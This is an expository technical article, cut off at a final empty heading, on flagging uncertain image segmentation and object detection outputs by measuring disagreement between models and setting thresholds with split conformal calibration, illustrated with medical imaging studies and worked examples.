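# Flagging uncertain segmentation and detection outputs with model disagreement and split conformal calibration

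## The problem and the calibration method

In computer vision, a segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to an object, such as a tumour in a scan. A detection model draws rectangles around objects and names the objects. Both make mistakes, and in most uses nobody has time to check every output.

Flagging by disagreement is one way to decide which outputs a person should review. Several models process the same image. The simplest setup has a primary model, whose output is used, and a referee model, which runs only as a check. A program computes a disagreement score, which is higher the more the models' outputs differ. The system flags outputs with scores above a threshold for human review and accepts the rest. Split conformal calibration is a statistical method for setting that threshold, using a set of images for which the right answer is already known.

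### What the models output, and why failures go unseen

Most segmentation networks produce a softmax score for each class at every pixel. The scores at each pixel lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The segmentation mask assigns each pixel its highest-scoring class, as *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol, 2024) describes. With only two classes, object and background, the mask is a grid of ones and zeros. A detector produces a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class name and a confidence score, and the number of boxes varies from image to image. So a detector can put a box in the wrong place, give it the wrong class, miss an object or report one that isn't there.

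Grading an output takes a reference label, usually a mask or a set of boxes that an expert drew. The two common grades are Dice and IoU (intersection over union). Write A for the predicted region, B for the reference region and |A| for the number of pixels in A. Then:

- Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)
- IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the reference mask has 100 pixels, the predicted mask has 80, and they share 60. Dice is 2·60/(100 + 80), about 0.67, and IoU is 60/(100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. The same formulas apply to boxes, with areas in place of pixel counts. Both measures run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and since Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), they always rank two outputs in the same order. If both regions are empty, the formulas give 0/0, so users must choose a convention for that case.

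A failure is an output whose grade falls below a limit fixed in advance. With the limit at Dice 0.5 (the same as IoU 1/3), the mask above passes. A mask of the same size that shared only 40 pixels with the reference would score 80/180, about 0.44, and fail.

At run time there is no B. A mask that misses the tumour altogether is still a valid grid of ones and zeros, so later software will process it without an error message. Softmax scores give poor warning of such errors. Mossina and colleagues point out that the top score tends to be very close to 1, sometimes even on ambiguous inputs. This is because softmax only squeezes a network's internal activations into the range from 0 to 1, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. That step doesn't ensure that predictions scored 0.98 are correct 98% of the time.

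A referee model supplies a signal that does not depend on the primary model's own confidence, but the size of that signal has no fixed meaning. If the disagreement score is 1 − Dice between the two models' masks, a sideways shift of one pixel produces a score of 0.25 for a square of 4 by 4 pixels. The same shift produces only 0.025 for a square of 40 by 40 pixels, where a score of 0.25 would indicate a serious error. The score also depends on which two models are compared. Even if it ranked every image perfectly from best to worst, labelled examples would still be needed to set the threshold for flagging an image.

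### Split conformal prediction, step by step

In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) present conformal prediction as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into one with a guarantee. One of their examples is the variance of predictions across an ensemble of models, which is closely related to model disagreement.

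Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. Vovk had been a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, and the nonconformity score grew out of work on what makes a sequence look random. Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version in 2002, and Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003. Part of the mathematics dates to the 1940s, when statisticians were building closely related "tolerance regions". Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues later brought the method to a much wider audience in the United States.

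The method's original job is to produce a prediction set. For an input x whose true label y is unknown, it returns a set C(x) of candidate labels that contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, where the user picks the error level α. The probability that the set contains the truth is its coverage. The split version goes like this:

1. Train a model on one body of data and then freeze it.
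2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger when the label y fits the model's output for x less well.
3. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training or tuning (the calibration set), and compute the score of each with its true label.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up", and let q be the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
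5. For a new input x, put into C(x) every candidate label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

In image classification, a common score is 1 minus the softmax value of the true class. The prediction set for a new image then contains every class whose softmax value is at least 1 − q.

Segmentation needs something else, because nobody can list all possible masks. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, widen the predicted mask by a thin rim of pixels, again and again. Their nonconformity score is the number of rounds it takes until the widened mask contains a chosen fraction of the reference mask. Calibration gives a number of rounds q, and every new mask gets widened q times. (Their formula for q asks for the k-th largest score. That must be a slip, since the rule needs the k-th smallest, and the coverage they report fits only the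 k-th smallest.)

The method was tested on polyps in colonoscopy images, with a segmentation network called PraNet. At α = 0.1, with 90% of the reference pixels to be contained, the average q was about 6 rounds and the widened masks were about 25% larger than the originals. Over 36 random splits of the data into calibration and test images, the widened masks met the requirement on an average of 90.9% of test images. At α = 0.05, with 99% of the pixels to be contained, the average q rose to about 59 rounds and the widened masks were more than four times the size of the originals. They met the requirement on an average of 95.5% of test images, consistent with the guarantee, but it is unclear whether masks that large would be useful to a doctor.

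The coverage guarantee holds for any model and any score, but the quality of the score determines whether the prediction sets are useful. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even if the scores were pure noise, the method would still reach its coverage by returning random sets of labels, large enough to contain the true label at the required rate.

### Why the k-th smallest score works

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define random variables as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this. So do images drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive, although those draws are not independent, because no image can be drawn twice. The setup is like a shuffled deck of n + 1 labelled images,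 where n are dealt for calibration and the remaining one is the new image. The argument below does not apply if the calibration images all come from the morning and the new ones from the afternoon, because the deck has not been shuffled.

Now suppose the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. The score function was already frozen when these examples arrived, so it treats them all alike, and their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. The rest is counting:

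- The new example's score, computed with its true label, has some rank among all n + 1 scores. By exchangeability that rank is equally likely to be 1, 2, and so on up to n + 1.
- The probability that the rank is k or lower is therefore k/(n + 1).
- The rank is k or lower exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below the new score. That is the same as the new score being no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration score.
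- The new score being no larger than q is, by step 5, the same as the true label being in C(x).

So the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. We can't compute the new example's score because its true label is unknown, but the argument only requires that the score exists.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. The new score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of them it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, so coverage is exactly 90%.

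The rule uses n + 1 because the new example also takes a place in the ranking. With n = 100, the rule gives k = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91 and coverage of about 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or about 89.1%.

Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), but many ties can make the excess larger, which matters for scores that take few values. In Mossina and Friedrich's experiments on white blood cell images, the average threshold at α = 0.1 was only about one round of widening, so many images must have shared the same score. Average coverage was 95.2% against a target of 90%, and ties probably explain part of the gap.

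The same counting shows how small a calibration set can be. For α = 0.05 and n = 19, k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 calibration scores. The new score exceeds it with probability 1/20, which just meets the limit set by α. With n = 18, the new score exceeds the largest calibration score with probability 1/19, about 5.3%, which is too often, and there is no larger score to use instead. The formula gives k = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19 when there are only 18 scores, so q is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible label. In general, a finite threshold requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, or 9 examples for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01. A sensible calibration set is much larger than these minimums because coverage varies with the examples drawn for calibration.

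The proof also depends on the freezing in step 1, which is easy to violate by accident. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration examples. Coverage of 1 − α is then no longer guaranteed, even with exchangeable data, because the choice of model depended on the calibration examples but not on the new one. Choosing a referee model that way would be the same mistake. The error level α also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. Mossina and colleagues suggest keeping two calibration sets, one for experiments and one for computing the final threshold.

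### An average, and what it leaves open

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new example. For a particular calibration set, the long-run coverage will be somewhat above or below k/(n + 1).

The guarantee also does not apply to each image individually. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. The prediction sets always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one, so coverage is 90%. If the small group were the patients from one scanner, a hospital could meet its 90% guarantee while its prediction sets missed the truth for every one of those patients.

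Coverage of 1 − α for every individual input would rule this out, but no method can achieve it without assumptions about the distribution of the data. It is possible to calibrate separately within groups defined beforehand, as long as each group has enough examples. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty, and they compare this to the old mistake of reading a 95% confidence interval as a statement about one particular interval. So for a reviewer, "90% coverage" does not mean that a particular mask has a 90% chance of being right.

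### A set is not a flag

The results proved so far are about whether a prediction set contains the truth. A flag is a yes-or-no decision about an output, so it requires a separate guarantee.

The coverage guarantee applies to all images together, so it may not hold for the images a system accepts after flagging those with large prediction sets. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 90 images out of 100, and the system flags the 50 images with the largest sets. All ten misses could be among the 50 accepted images. The sets would then miss the truth on 20% of the accepted images, twice the rate that α = 0.1 seems to allow. A good score would make this unlikely, but the theorem does not rule it out.

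The rank argument can still support a flag directly, but what it then bounds is the false-flag rate, the share of acceptable outputs that get flagged. For outlier detection, Angelopoulos and Bates compute a score that depends on the input alone on n clean examples, set q by the usual rule, and flag a new input if its score is above q. A new clean input then gets a flag with probability at most α. The same method works with a disagreement score, because computing it takes the models' outputs and no reference label. If the calibration set consists of 99 acceptable outputs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest disagreement score among them, and another acceptable output has at most a 10% chance of a flag.

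The calibration puts no limit on the missed-failure rate, the share of failures that the system accepts. If a random number replaced the disagreement score, the false-flag rate would still be at most 10%, but the system would accept about 90% of the failures. The disagreement score should do much better than a random number, except on shared errors, where the models make the same mistake and so disagree little.

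The choice of calibration examples matters just as much. If the 99 examples are drawn from all the system's outputs, good and bad, the same calculation bounds the share of all outputs that get flagged. A manager might want that number to plan reviewers' hours, but it is not an error rate. So "calibrated at 10%" means little for a flag unless the rate is specified, and each of the several possible error rates needs its own calibration.

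## Choosing the models and measuring disagreement between masks

A disagreement flag can catch an error only if the referee model does not make the same error. For masks of ones and zeros this is simple arithmetic. At a pixel where two masks differ, exactly one of them is wrong. At a pixel where they match, they are both right or both wrong. So if the primary model is wrong on a share e₁ of the pixels, the referee on a share e₂, and both at once on a share b, then:

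share of pixels where the masks differ = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Suppose e₁ and e₂ are both 5%. If the errors are independent, b is 0.25% and the masks differ on 9.5% of the pixels. If the two models make exactly the same errors, b is 5% and the masks are identical.

A useful referee makes few errors, and makes them in different places from the primary model. If the referee is often wrong, it disagrees with the primary model on many images where the primary model was right, which leads to false flags.

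### Why separately trained models differ where they are wrong

A segmentation network has millions of adjustable weights, and many different settings of those weights fit the training images about equally well. Two training runs that start from different random weights end at different settings. On a new image that resembles the training images, both networks produce nearly the same mask because the training labels largely determine it. On an unfamiliar image, the labels don't determine the mask, so each network's output depends on chance differences between the runs. Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023), in *AI in the Loop*, give a similar explanation for models trained on different parts of one dataset.

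Networks often disagree where the mask is wrong. *Deep neural network ensemble for on-the-fly quality control-driven segmentation of cardiac MRI* includes maps showing, for each pixel, how many of six networks marked it as heart muscle. In one example, the networks disagreed mostly in one part of the heart wall, where the automatic mask also differed from the expert's. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) also found disagreement alongside errors in prostate scans. Some test scans showed a coil inside the patient's body, which no training scan had. The masks for these scans failed badly, but they also varied a lot between networks, so many of the failures were still detectable.

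This explanation only covers errors that come from a lack of evidence. If the training labels contain a mistake, every model that learns them well will repeat it. Models can also pick up the same misleading cue. Zenk and colleagues show a kidney scan on which an ensemble marked masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney. The networks agreed on the wrong region, so measuring their disagreement did not flag the error. The kidney test scans were a random sample from the same collection as the training scans, so this scan did not come from an unfamiliar hospital or scanner.

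### Where to get a second model

The simplest way to get several models is to train one architecture several times on the same images and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. Researchers call the result a deep ensemble. It takes more compute to train than a single model.

Many medical imaging groups already have a set of models that looks similar. nnU-Net, a widely used program for training medical segmentation networks, splits the training images into five parts, called folds, and trains five models, each on four of the five parts. The original purpose of this cross-validation is to estimate accuracy, but the five models are there afterwards and cost nothing extra. (Each of them has seen most of the training images, so those images can't also serve as a calibration set.)

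Fold models also differ from one another because each is trained on a different subset of the scans. If most of the training scans with a rare type of tumour are in one fold, the model that never saw that fold may disagree with the rest on such tumours, even if a model trained on all the scans would have handled them well. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) checked 14 segmentation studies that used ensembles to measure uncertainty, and found that researchers often ignore this source of disagreement. Ten of the studies claimed to use a deep ensemble, but seven of those ten used models trained on cross-validation folds.

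Kirscher and colleagues then compared five seed models with five fold models on 19 pelvic MRI scans, 89 CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina. Segmentation accuracy was about the same. To compare the two as flags, they ranked the test images by disagreement and measured the average error (1 − Dice) of the accepted masks, averaged over all possible thresholds:

| Data | Five seeds | Five folds |
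|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 0.093 | 0.097 |
| CT | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Retina | 0.055 | 0.057 |

Kirscher and colleagues conclude that seed ensembles detect failures better than fold ensembles, but their results support this only weakly. The gaps are small, and none is marked as statistically significant. The seed models also trained on all the data and the fold models on 80% of it, which alone could explain a small lead. On retina images from a hospital held out of training, fold ensembles did better, although with a wide margin of error. Seed ensembles had a clearer advantage in matching pixel confidences to actual accuracy, but that matters less for a flag whose threshold comes from held-out images. Fold disagreement tracked disagreement between human experts slightly better on the CT and retina data. A team that already has fold models would probably lose little by using them, as long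 as it describes them correctly.

A third option is a referee with a different architecture. Networks built differently tend to pick up different cues, so they should share fewer errors. But they may still share training data. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared six open-source models that outline organs and bones, using 18 CT series from four patients and no reference labels. Visual inspection of every structure with less than 90% agreement revealed invalid vertebrae and ribs from some of the models. Five of the six models had trained on the same public dataset, TotalSegmentator. A labelling mistake in that dataset could therefore reappear in all five, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a mask was right.

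A foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data for use in many tasks, can also check the primary model's output. MedSAM, a medical foundation model, takes an image and a prompt, such as a box, and outlines the object in the box. It is attractive because it needs no further training, but something has to supply the box. If the box comes from the primary model's mask, MedSAM's output depends on the mask it is supposed to check. For example, if the primary model misses a polyp and marks a fold of the bowel wall instead, the box will surround the fold, and MedSAM will probably outline the fold too.

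### Four measures of disagreement

Let A₁, …, A_M be the masks from M models. Let p_m(v) be the probability model m assigns to "object" at pixel v, and let p̄(v) be the average of p_m(v) over the models.

The most direct measure takes the Dice of every pair of masks, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1:

D = 1 − [2 / (M(M − 1))] · Σ Dice(A_i, A_j), summed over all pairs i < j

With a primary model and one referee, the disagreement between their masks is 1 − Dice. Zenk and colleagues benchmarked methods on six sets of brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney images, and pairwise Dice between five models trained with different random seeds was the best overall. They also graded the masks by Dice, which might have favoured a score built from Dice. When they repeated the comparison with a grade based on the distance between outlines, the ranking of methods hardly changed.

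Pixel variance uses the probabilities, so it also registers differences that disappear when each model's output becomes a mask:

V(v) = (1/M) · Σ (p_m(v) − p̄(v))²

Mutual information compares the uncertainty of the average prediction with the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. Uncertainty here means entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. Then:

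I(v) = H(p̄(v)) − (1/M) · Σ H(p_m(v))

Mutual information measures only the disagreement between models, while the entropy of their average output also includes each model's own uncertainty. If two models both output 0.5 at a pixel, they agree, so the mutual information is 0, but the entropy of the average is 1 bit. If one outputs 0 and the other 1, both quantities are 1 bit.

Boundary agreement compares the outlines of two masks. P is the share of points on the first outline that lie within a few pixels of the second, and R is the share of points on the second that lie within the same distance of the first. Boundary agreement is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and the disagreement score is 1 − F1. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (Gupta and Singla, 2026) uses a tolerance of 3 pixels. With that tolerance, two outlines that run one pixel apart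 count as identical, but a wrongly placed object still produces a high disagreement score.

In a small example for the first two measures, three models process a 6 by 6 pixel image. Two mark the same 3 by 3 pixel square, and the third leaves out the square's right-hand column, so it marks 6 pixels instead of 9. All probabilities are 0 or 1.

- **Pairwise Dice:** the two full squares have a Dice of 1. Each full square has a Dice of 2·6/(9 + 6) = 0.8 with the smaller mask. The average is about 0.87, so D is about 0.13.
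- **Pixel variance:** the models differ at 3 pixels, where the probabilities are 1, 1 and 0. The variance at each of these pixels is 2/9, or about 0.22, and it is 0 everywhere else. The sum is about 0.67, and the average over the 36 pixels is about 0.019.

If the same masks are placed in an image of 60 by 60 pixels, D stays at 0.13, but the average variance falls to about 0.0002 because the image has a hundred times as many pixels and the new ones are background in every mask.

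### From a pixel map to one number

Variance and mutual information give one value per pixel, but flagging an image requires one value per image. Most studies average over all pixels. As the example shows, that average depends on how much background the image contains.

Summing the values without averaging them causes a different problem. Models nearly always differ a little along the edge of an object, because the exact edge is often a judgement call even for human experts, and a larger object has a longer edge. If the example is scaled up to a square of 30 by 30 pixels and one model again leaves out a single column, the summed variance is ten times as large, about 6.7, although the masks are much closer in relative terms and D drops to about 0.011. If the same image also contains a tumour of 3 by 3 pixels that one of the three models misses completely, the tumour adds only 2 to the sum,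 less than a third of what the harmless disagreement along the edge adds. A score of 1 − Dice computed for the tumour alone would be 0.67, so multi-class outputs should get a separate score for each class that matters.

*ValUES* (2024) confirmed in experiments on lung nodules that summed uncertainty rose with the size of the predicted object, and found that dividing the sum by that size removed the correlation. Zenk and colleagues tried leaving out a band of 4 pixels around each border before averaging, and also tried scoring each image by its most uncertain small patch. Both changes helped a little on some datasets. However, leaving out the border can remove the whole of an object that is only a few pixels wide.

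*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) shows that other rules have their own faults. One common rule averages only the pixels above a fixed level. If the level is 0.5 and two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.9. If the second value rises to 0.6, the score falls to 0.75, even though the image has become more uncertain. Another rule averages the most uncertain 10% of pixels, so cropping away low-uncertainty background raises the score. Guarino and colleagues tested the rules on ten datasets and found that the plain average was a poor choice, but no single rule was best on every dataset. They recommend combining several rules in a statistical model of what normal images look like.

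Combined scores have settings to tune, and the tuning has to use images outside the calibration set. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation Quality Prediction via Deep Learning Bayesian Modeling (2025)* describes a weighted sum of four uncertainty measures, with double weight on the one that tracked segmentation quality best in the experiments. Pairwise Dice has no weights to tune, so it is probably the best place to start.

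### An early flag with thresholds from human readers

Gottlich and colleagues used disagreement between fold models to flag scans. They trained nnU-Net to outline kidneys and kidney tumours, and for each new scan they computed the ten Dice values between pairs of the five fold models' masks. They summarised these values by the mean, median, minimum or maximum and flagged the scan if the summary fell below a threshold.

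The thresholds came from published measurements of how closely human readers agree. For MRI, a study of 17 patients with Wilms tumour, a kidney cancer, reported agreement of 0.87 before chemotherapy and 0.78 after it, and the threshold was the average, 0.825. For CT, the threshold was 0.90, based on two other studies.

With the median as the summary, the results for tumours were:

| Test scans | Flagged | Mean Dice, all scans | Mean Dice, accepted scans |
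|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 8 of 50 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CT | 8 of 50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Public CT dataset | 122 of 300 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The public scans differed from the training scans. They all came from one phase of contrast injection, and their tumours were generally smaller.

The choice of summary mattered a lot. On the 50 MRI scans, the minimum flagged 20, because a single pair of disagreeing models was enough to flag a scan. The maximum flagged only 4, and the final mask had a Dice of 0 on all of them.

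The flag clearly separated better masks from worse ones, but the thresholds are hard to defend. Gottlich and colleagues acknowledge that the human measurements came from quite different datasets, and they advise teams to run their own reader studies. Even a perfect reader study would measure only how much two people differ, not how many failed masks have a fold agreement above 0.90. Agreement between models also need not be on the same scale as agreement between people. Zenk and colleagues found that pairwise Dice ranked lung scans of COVID-19 patients well but differed substantially from the true Dice.

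### The polyp referee study

Gupta and Singla ran the most direct test of a primary model with a single referee, using still images from colonoscopies. Their primary model was YOLOv8n-Seg, a small and fast segmentation network. They trained it on Kvasir-SEG, a public set of polyp images, and tested it on 1,223 images from four other public datasets. They counted a mask as a failure if its Dice against the reference was below 0.5, which was the case for 236 images (19%).

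They tried four referees:

- a second YOLOv8n-Seg from a separate training run
- SegFormer-B0, which uses the transformer architecture
- UNet++, a convolutional network with a different design
- MedSAM, prompted with a box around the primary model's mask

The first three models were trained on the same Kvasir-SEG images as the primary model. The second YOLO model started from pretrained weights, probably the same ones as the primary model, so it may have been less independent than a model trained from scratch.

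The main result is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen acceptable output, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gupta and Singla also compared the referees with two signals that need only the primary model. For test-time augmentation, they ran the primary model on nine versions of the image, some flipped, blurred or brightened, and counted how many produced no mask. The shape baseline measured how circular the mask was.

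| Signal | All 1,223 images | Without empty masks |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| UNet++ | 0.938 | not reported |
| Second YOLOv8n-Seg | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| MedSAM, prompted | 0.863 | not reported |
| Shape (circularity) | 0.927 | 0.709 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.905 | 0.621 |

The right-hand column uses 1,046 images, except for the second YOLO, where excluding the empty masks of both models left 975. The two referees' scores in that column are therefore only roughly comparable.

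Empty masks inflate the scores for all images. The primary model marked nothing on 177 of the 236 failures, and a single line of code can find an empty mask. Ranking those 177 images as the worst and all the others in random order would give an ROC-AUC of 177/236 + ½ · 59/236, or 0.875, which is higher than MedSAM's. At the threshold Gupta and Singla chose for it, MedSAM flagged exactly 177 images, all of them failures, and missed the other 59. By their scoring rule, those 177 must be the images with an empty primary mask, so there is no sign that MedSAM detected anything beyond empty masks. Gupta and Singla attribute this to its dependence on the primary model's box, which is plausible, but MedSAM was also the only referee that had not trained on Kvasir-SEG.

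SegFormer did add information. On images where both models produced a mask, it still scored 0.876, well ahead of the two baselines. The comparison is a little unfair to test-time augmentation, because that baseline counts empty masks and has little left to detect once images with empty masks are excluded.

The result did not depend much on the definition of failure. With the second YOLO as referee, ROC-AUC fell only from 0.940 to 0.911 as the Dice limit for failure rose from 0.3 to 0.7. With the same referee, accepting only the half of the images with the highest agreement raised the mean Dice from 0.731 to 0.911.

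Gupta and Singla also tested other ways to compare the masks. With SegFormer as referee, the distance between the centres of the two masks scored 0.951 and boundary agreement scored 0.949. The ratio of the two areas scored only 0.463, but that number must be a mistake. By their definition, the ratio is 0 whenever only the primary mask is empty, which puts 177 of the 236 failures at the bottom of the ranking and guarantees a score of at least 0.75. The reported score therefore doesn't support their conclusion that size is a poor signal.

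A flag also needs a threshold. For each referee, Gupta and Singla used the test images to pick the threshold with the largest gap between the share of failures flagged and the share of acceptable outputs flagged. By their reported rates, the flag with SegFormer caught about 211 of the 236 failures and also flagged about 66 of the 987 acceptable outputs. It therefore missed about 11% of failures overall, but the misses were uneven, since it caught all 177 empty masks and only about 34 of the other 59 failures. Because the threshold was fitted to the test images, results would probably be somewhat worse on new images, even from the same sources. None of these rates has a conformal guarantee.

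### Shared errors and empty masks

In one example image from the polyp study, the primary model and SegFormer made an ordinary shared error. They drew similar outlines, with an agreement Dice of 0.793, but the primary model's Dice against the reference was only 0.467. A threshold strict enough to flag this image would also flag many good masks.

Most of the shared errors in the study were simpler: neither model marked anything. With the second YOLO as referee, the test images split up like this:

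| Masks | Images | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 130 | 130 |
| Only the primary mask empty | 47 | 47 |
| Only the referee mask empty | 71 | 12 |
| Neither empty | 975 | 47 |

On the 177 images where the primary model marked nothing, the second YOLO also marked nothing in 130, or 73%. SegFormer's mask was empty in only 25, or 12%, of the original 202 images with an empty primary mask. Gupta and Singla removed those 25 from the test set, leaving the 177. This is good evidence that a different architecture reduces shared errors, at least for this primary model.

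Dice is undefined for two empty masks, so Gupta and Singla set the agreement to 0, which flags the image. One could instead set it to 1, since the two masks are identical. With the second YOLO as referee, that choice would give perfect agreement to 130 of the 236 failures, so the flag would miss 55% of them at any useful threshold. ROC-AUC would fall from 0.923 to about 0.39, which is worse than chance.

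Setting the agreement to 0 when both masks are empty works here because every image contains a polyp, so an empty mask is always wrong. In a full colonoscopy video, most frames contain no polyp, so two empty masks are usually both right. For example, a video might have 10,000 frames, 500 of them with a polyp. Both models might mark nothing on the 9,500 frames without a polyp and also miss the polyp on 50 of the others. With the agreement set to 0, the system would flag all 9,550 of these frames, which is too many for it to be useful. With the agreement set to 1, it would flag none of them and accept the 50 frames where both models missed the polyp.

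For video like this, two empty masks have to count as agreement, and grading has to treat an empty mask on a frame without a polyp as a success. The 50 missed polyps then need a separate check. Pixel probabilities can help, because a model that outputs 0.4 at the polyp and one that outputs 0.01 both produce an empty mask, but the variance still reflects the difference. Reviewers can also check a random sample of the frames where both masks are empty to at least estimate how often both models miss a polyp.

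Frames where only one mask is empty also need a rule. Their Dice is 0 however small the other mask is, so a stray five-pixel speck gets the maximum disagreement score. If most frames have no polyp, such specks could fill the review queue. Ignoring masks below a minimum size would prevent this but would also hide very small polyps, so a doctor should fix the limit before calibration.

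## Measuring disagreement between detectors

Two masks of the same image are easy to compare because both give a value to every pixel. Detectors return lists of boxes, and the lists often differ in length. If one detector returns five boxes and another returns seven, a program must match the boxes that refer to the same object before it can measure how far apart they are. At least two of the seven boxes will have no match.

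### From lists of boxes to candidate objects

Standard parts are enough to build a disagreement score for M detectors:

1. Pool the boxes from all the detectors, keeping a record of which detector produced each one.
2. Take the box with the highest confidence. From each of the other detectors, add the box that overlaps it most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. Together these boxes form a group, which stands for one candidate object.
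3. Take the group out of the pool and repeat step 2 until no boxes are left.
4. Count the detectors that found the object. If m of them did, the missing share is 1 − m/M.
5. Compute the standard deviation of each of the four box coordinates within the group. Divide the values for the left and right edges by the average box width, and those for the top and bottom edges by the average height. The average of the four results is the location spread.
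6. Compute the label conflict, which is the share of the m detectors whose class differs from the most common class in the group.

The simplest disagreement score for an object is the sum of the missing share, the location spread and the label conflict. A team could weight the three parts differently, as long as it chooses the weights without using the calibration set.

Suppose detectors A, B and C process a street scene:

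- All three find a car 100 pixels wide. They agree on its class and on its top and bottom edges, but B's box is 5 pixels to the right of A's, and C's is 5 pixels to the right of B's.
- A and B find a two-wheeler about 40 pixels wide and 40 high. B's box is 4 pixels further right and 4 pixels lower. A's label is "bicycle" and B's is "motorcycle".
- Only C reports a pedestrian.

| Candidate | Detectors | Missing share | Location spread | Label conflict | Object score |
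|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Two-wheeler | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

For the car, the standard deviation of the left edge is about 4.1 pixels, or 0.041 of the width. The right edge has the same standard deviation, and the top and bottom edges have 0, so the average over the four edges is 0.02. Each of the two-wheeler's coordinates has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, or 0.05 of its size.

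Without the missing share, the pedestrian would look like the most certain object in the image even though it has the least support, because a single box has no spread and no label conflict. Step 2 ignores the class so that the two-wheeler counts as one object. If the program grouped only boxes with the same label, it would record a bicycle found by one detector and a motorcycle found by another, and a reviewer would get two flags for the same object.

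Flagging the whole image requires one score per image. The highest object score is 0.88 and the average is 0.52. If the street also contained ten more cars with scores of 0.02, the average would fall to about 0.14, although the two-wheeler and the pedestrian would be as doubtful as before. The maximum would stay at 0.88, so it is the safer choice for finding single errors. However, it leads to more false flags in crowded images, because more objects give more chances for one high score.

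The type of error a reviewer should look for depends on which detector is the primary model. If it is C, the output includes the pedestrian, which may be a false alarm. If it is A, the output omits the pedestrian, and the flag marks a possible missed detection.

As with masks, a shift of a few pixels matters much more for small objects. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are 3 pixels apart in both directions, their IoU is only 0.32, so they end up in separate groups, as if each detector had found something the other missed. A single threshold would therefore flag many small objects for harmless differences. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) addresses a similar problem in recognising boxes that a single detector draws around objects of a class it never learned. The method ranks each box only against boxes of similar size,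 and ranks boxes that touch the image border separately from those that don't. In a constructed example with small and large boxes, ranking within each size raised ROC-AUC from 0.71 to 0.92. The same grouping could be used for disagreement scores if each group has enough calibration examples.

### Guarantees per object and per image

A calibration example can be one object or one whole image, and the guarantee applies to whichever is chosen. With objects, an error level of 10% means that on average at most one object in ten is handled wrongly. Most images can still contain an error. If each object had an independent 10% chance of error, an image with ten objects would have a 35% chance of being entirely right.

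Counting by object also gives crowded images more weight. If 99 calibration images contain one object each and another contains 100 people, that one image supplies just over half of the calibration examples, so a threshold fitted to them depends heavily on it.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) focuses on guarantees per image, partly because these need a milder assumption than guarantees per object. Objects in one image share the same fog, camera and lighting, so their errors tend to occur together. Treating them as separate examples implicitly assumes they are independent. Images from separate scenes are closer to independent, but neighbouring frames of one video are not.

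A guarantee per image requires a definition of failure for the whole image. A strict definition counts an image as a failure if the detector misses a single object. A looser one uses the share of objects missed, so one miss among twenty counts as 0.05 and one miss among two counts as 0.5. Calibration per image is the natural choice for a flag that sends whole images to a reviewer, while calibration per object makes more sense if the reviewer sees one cropped box at a time.

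### Which objects enter calibration

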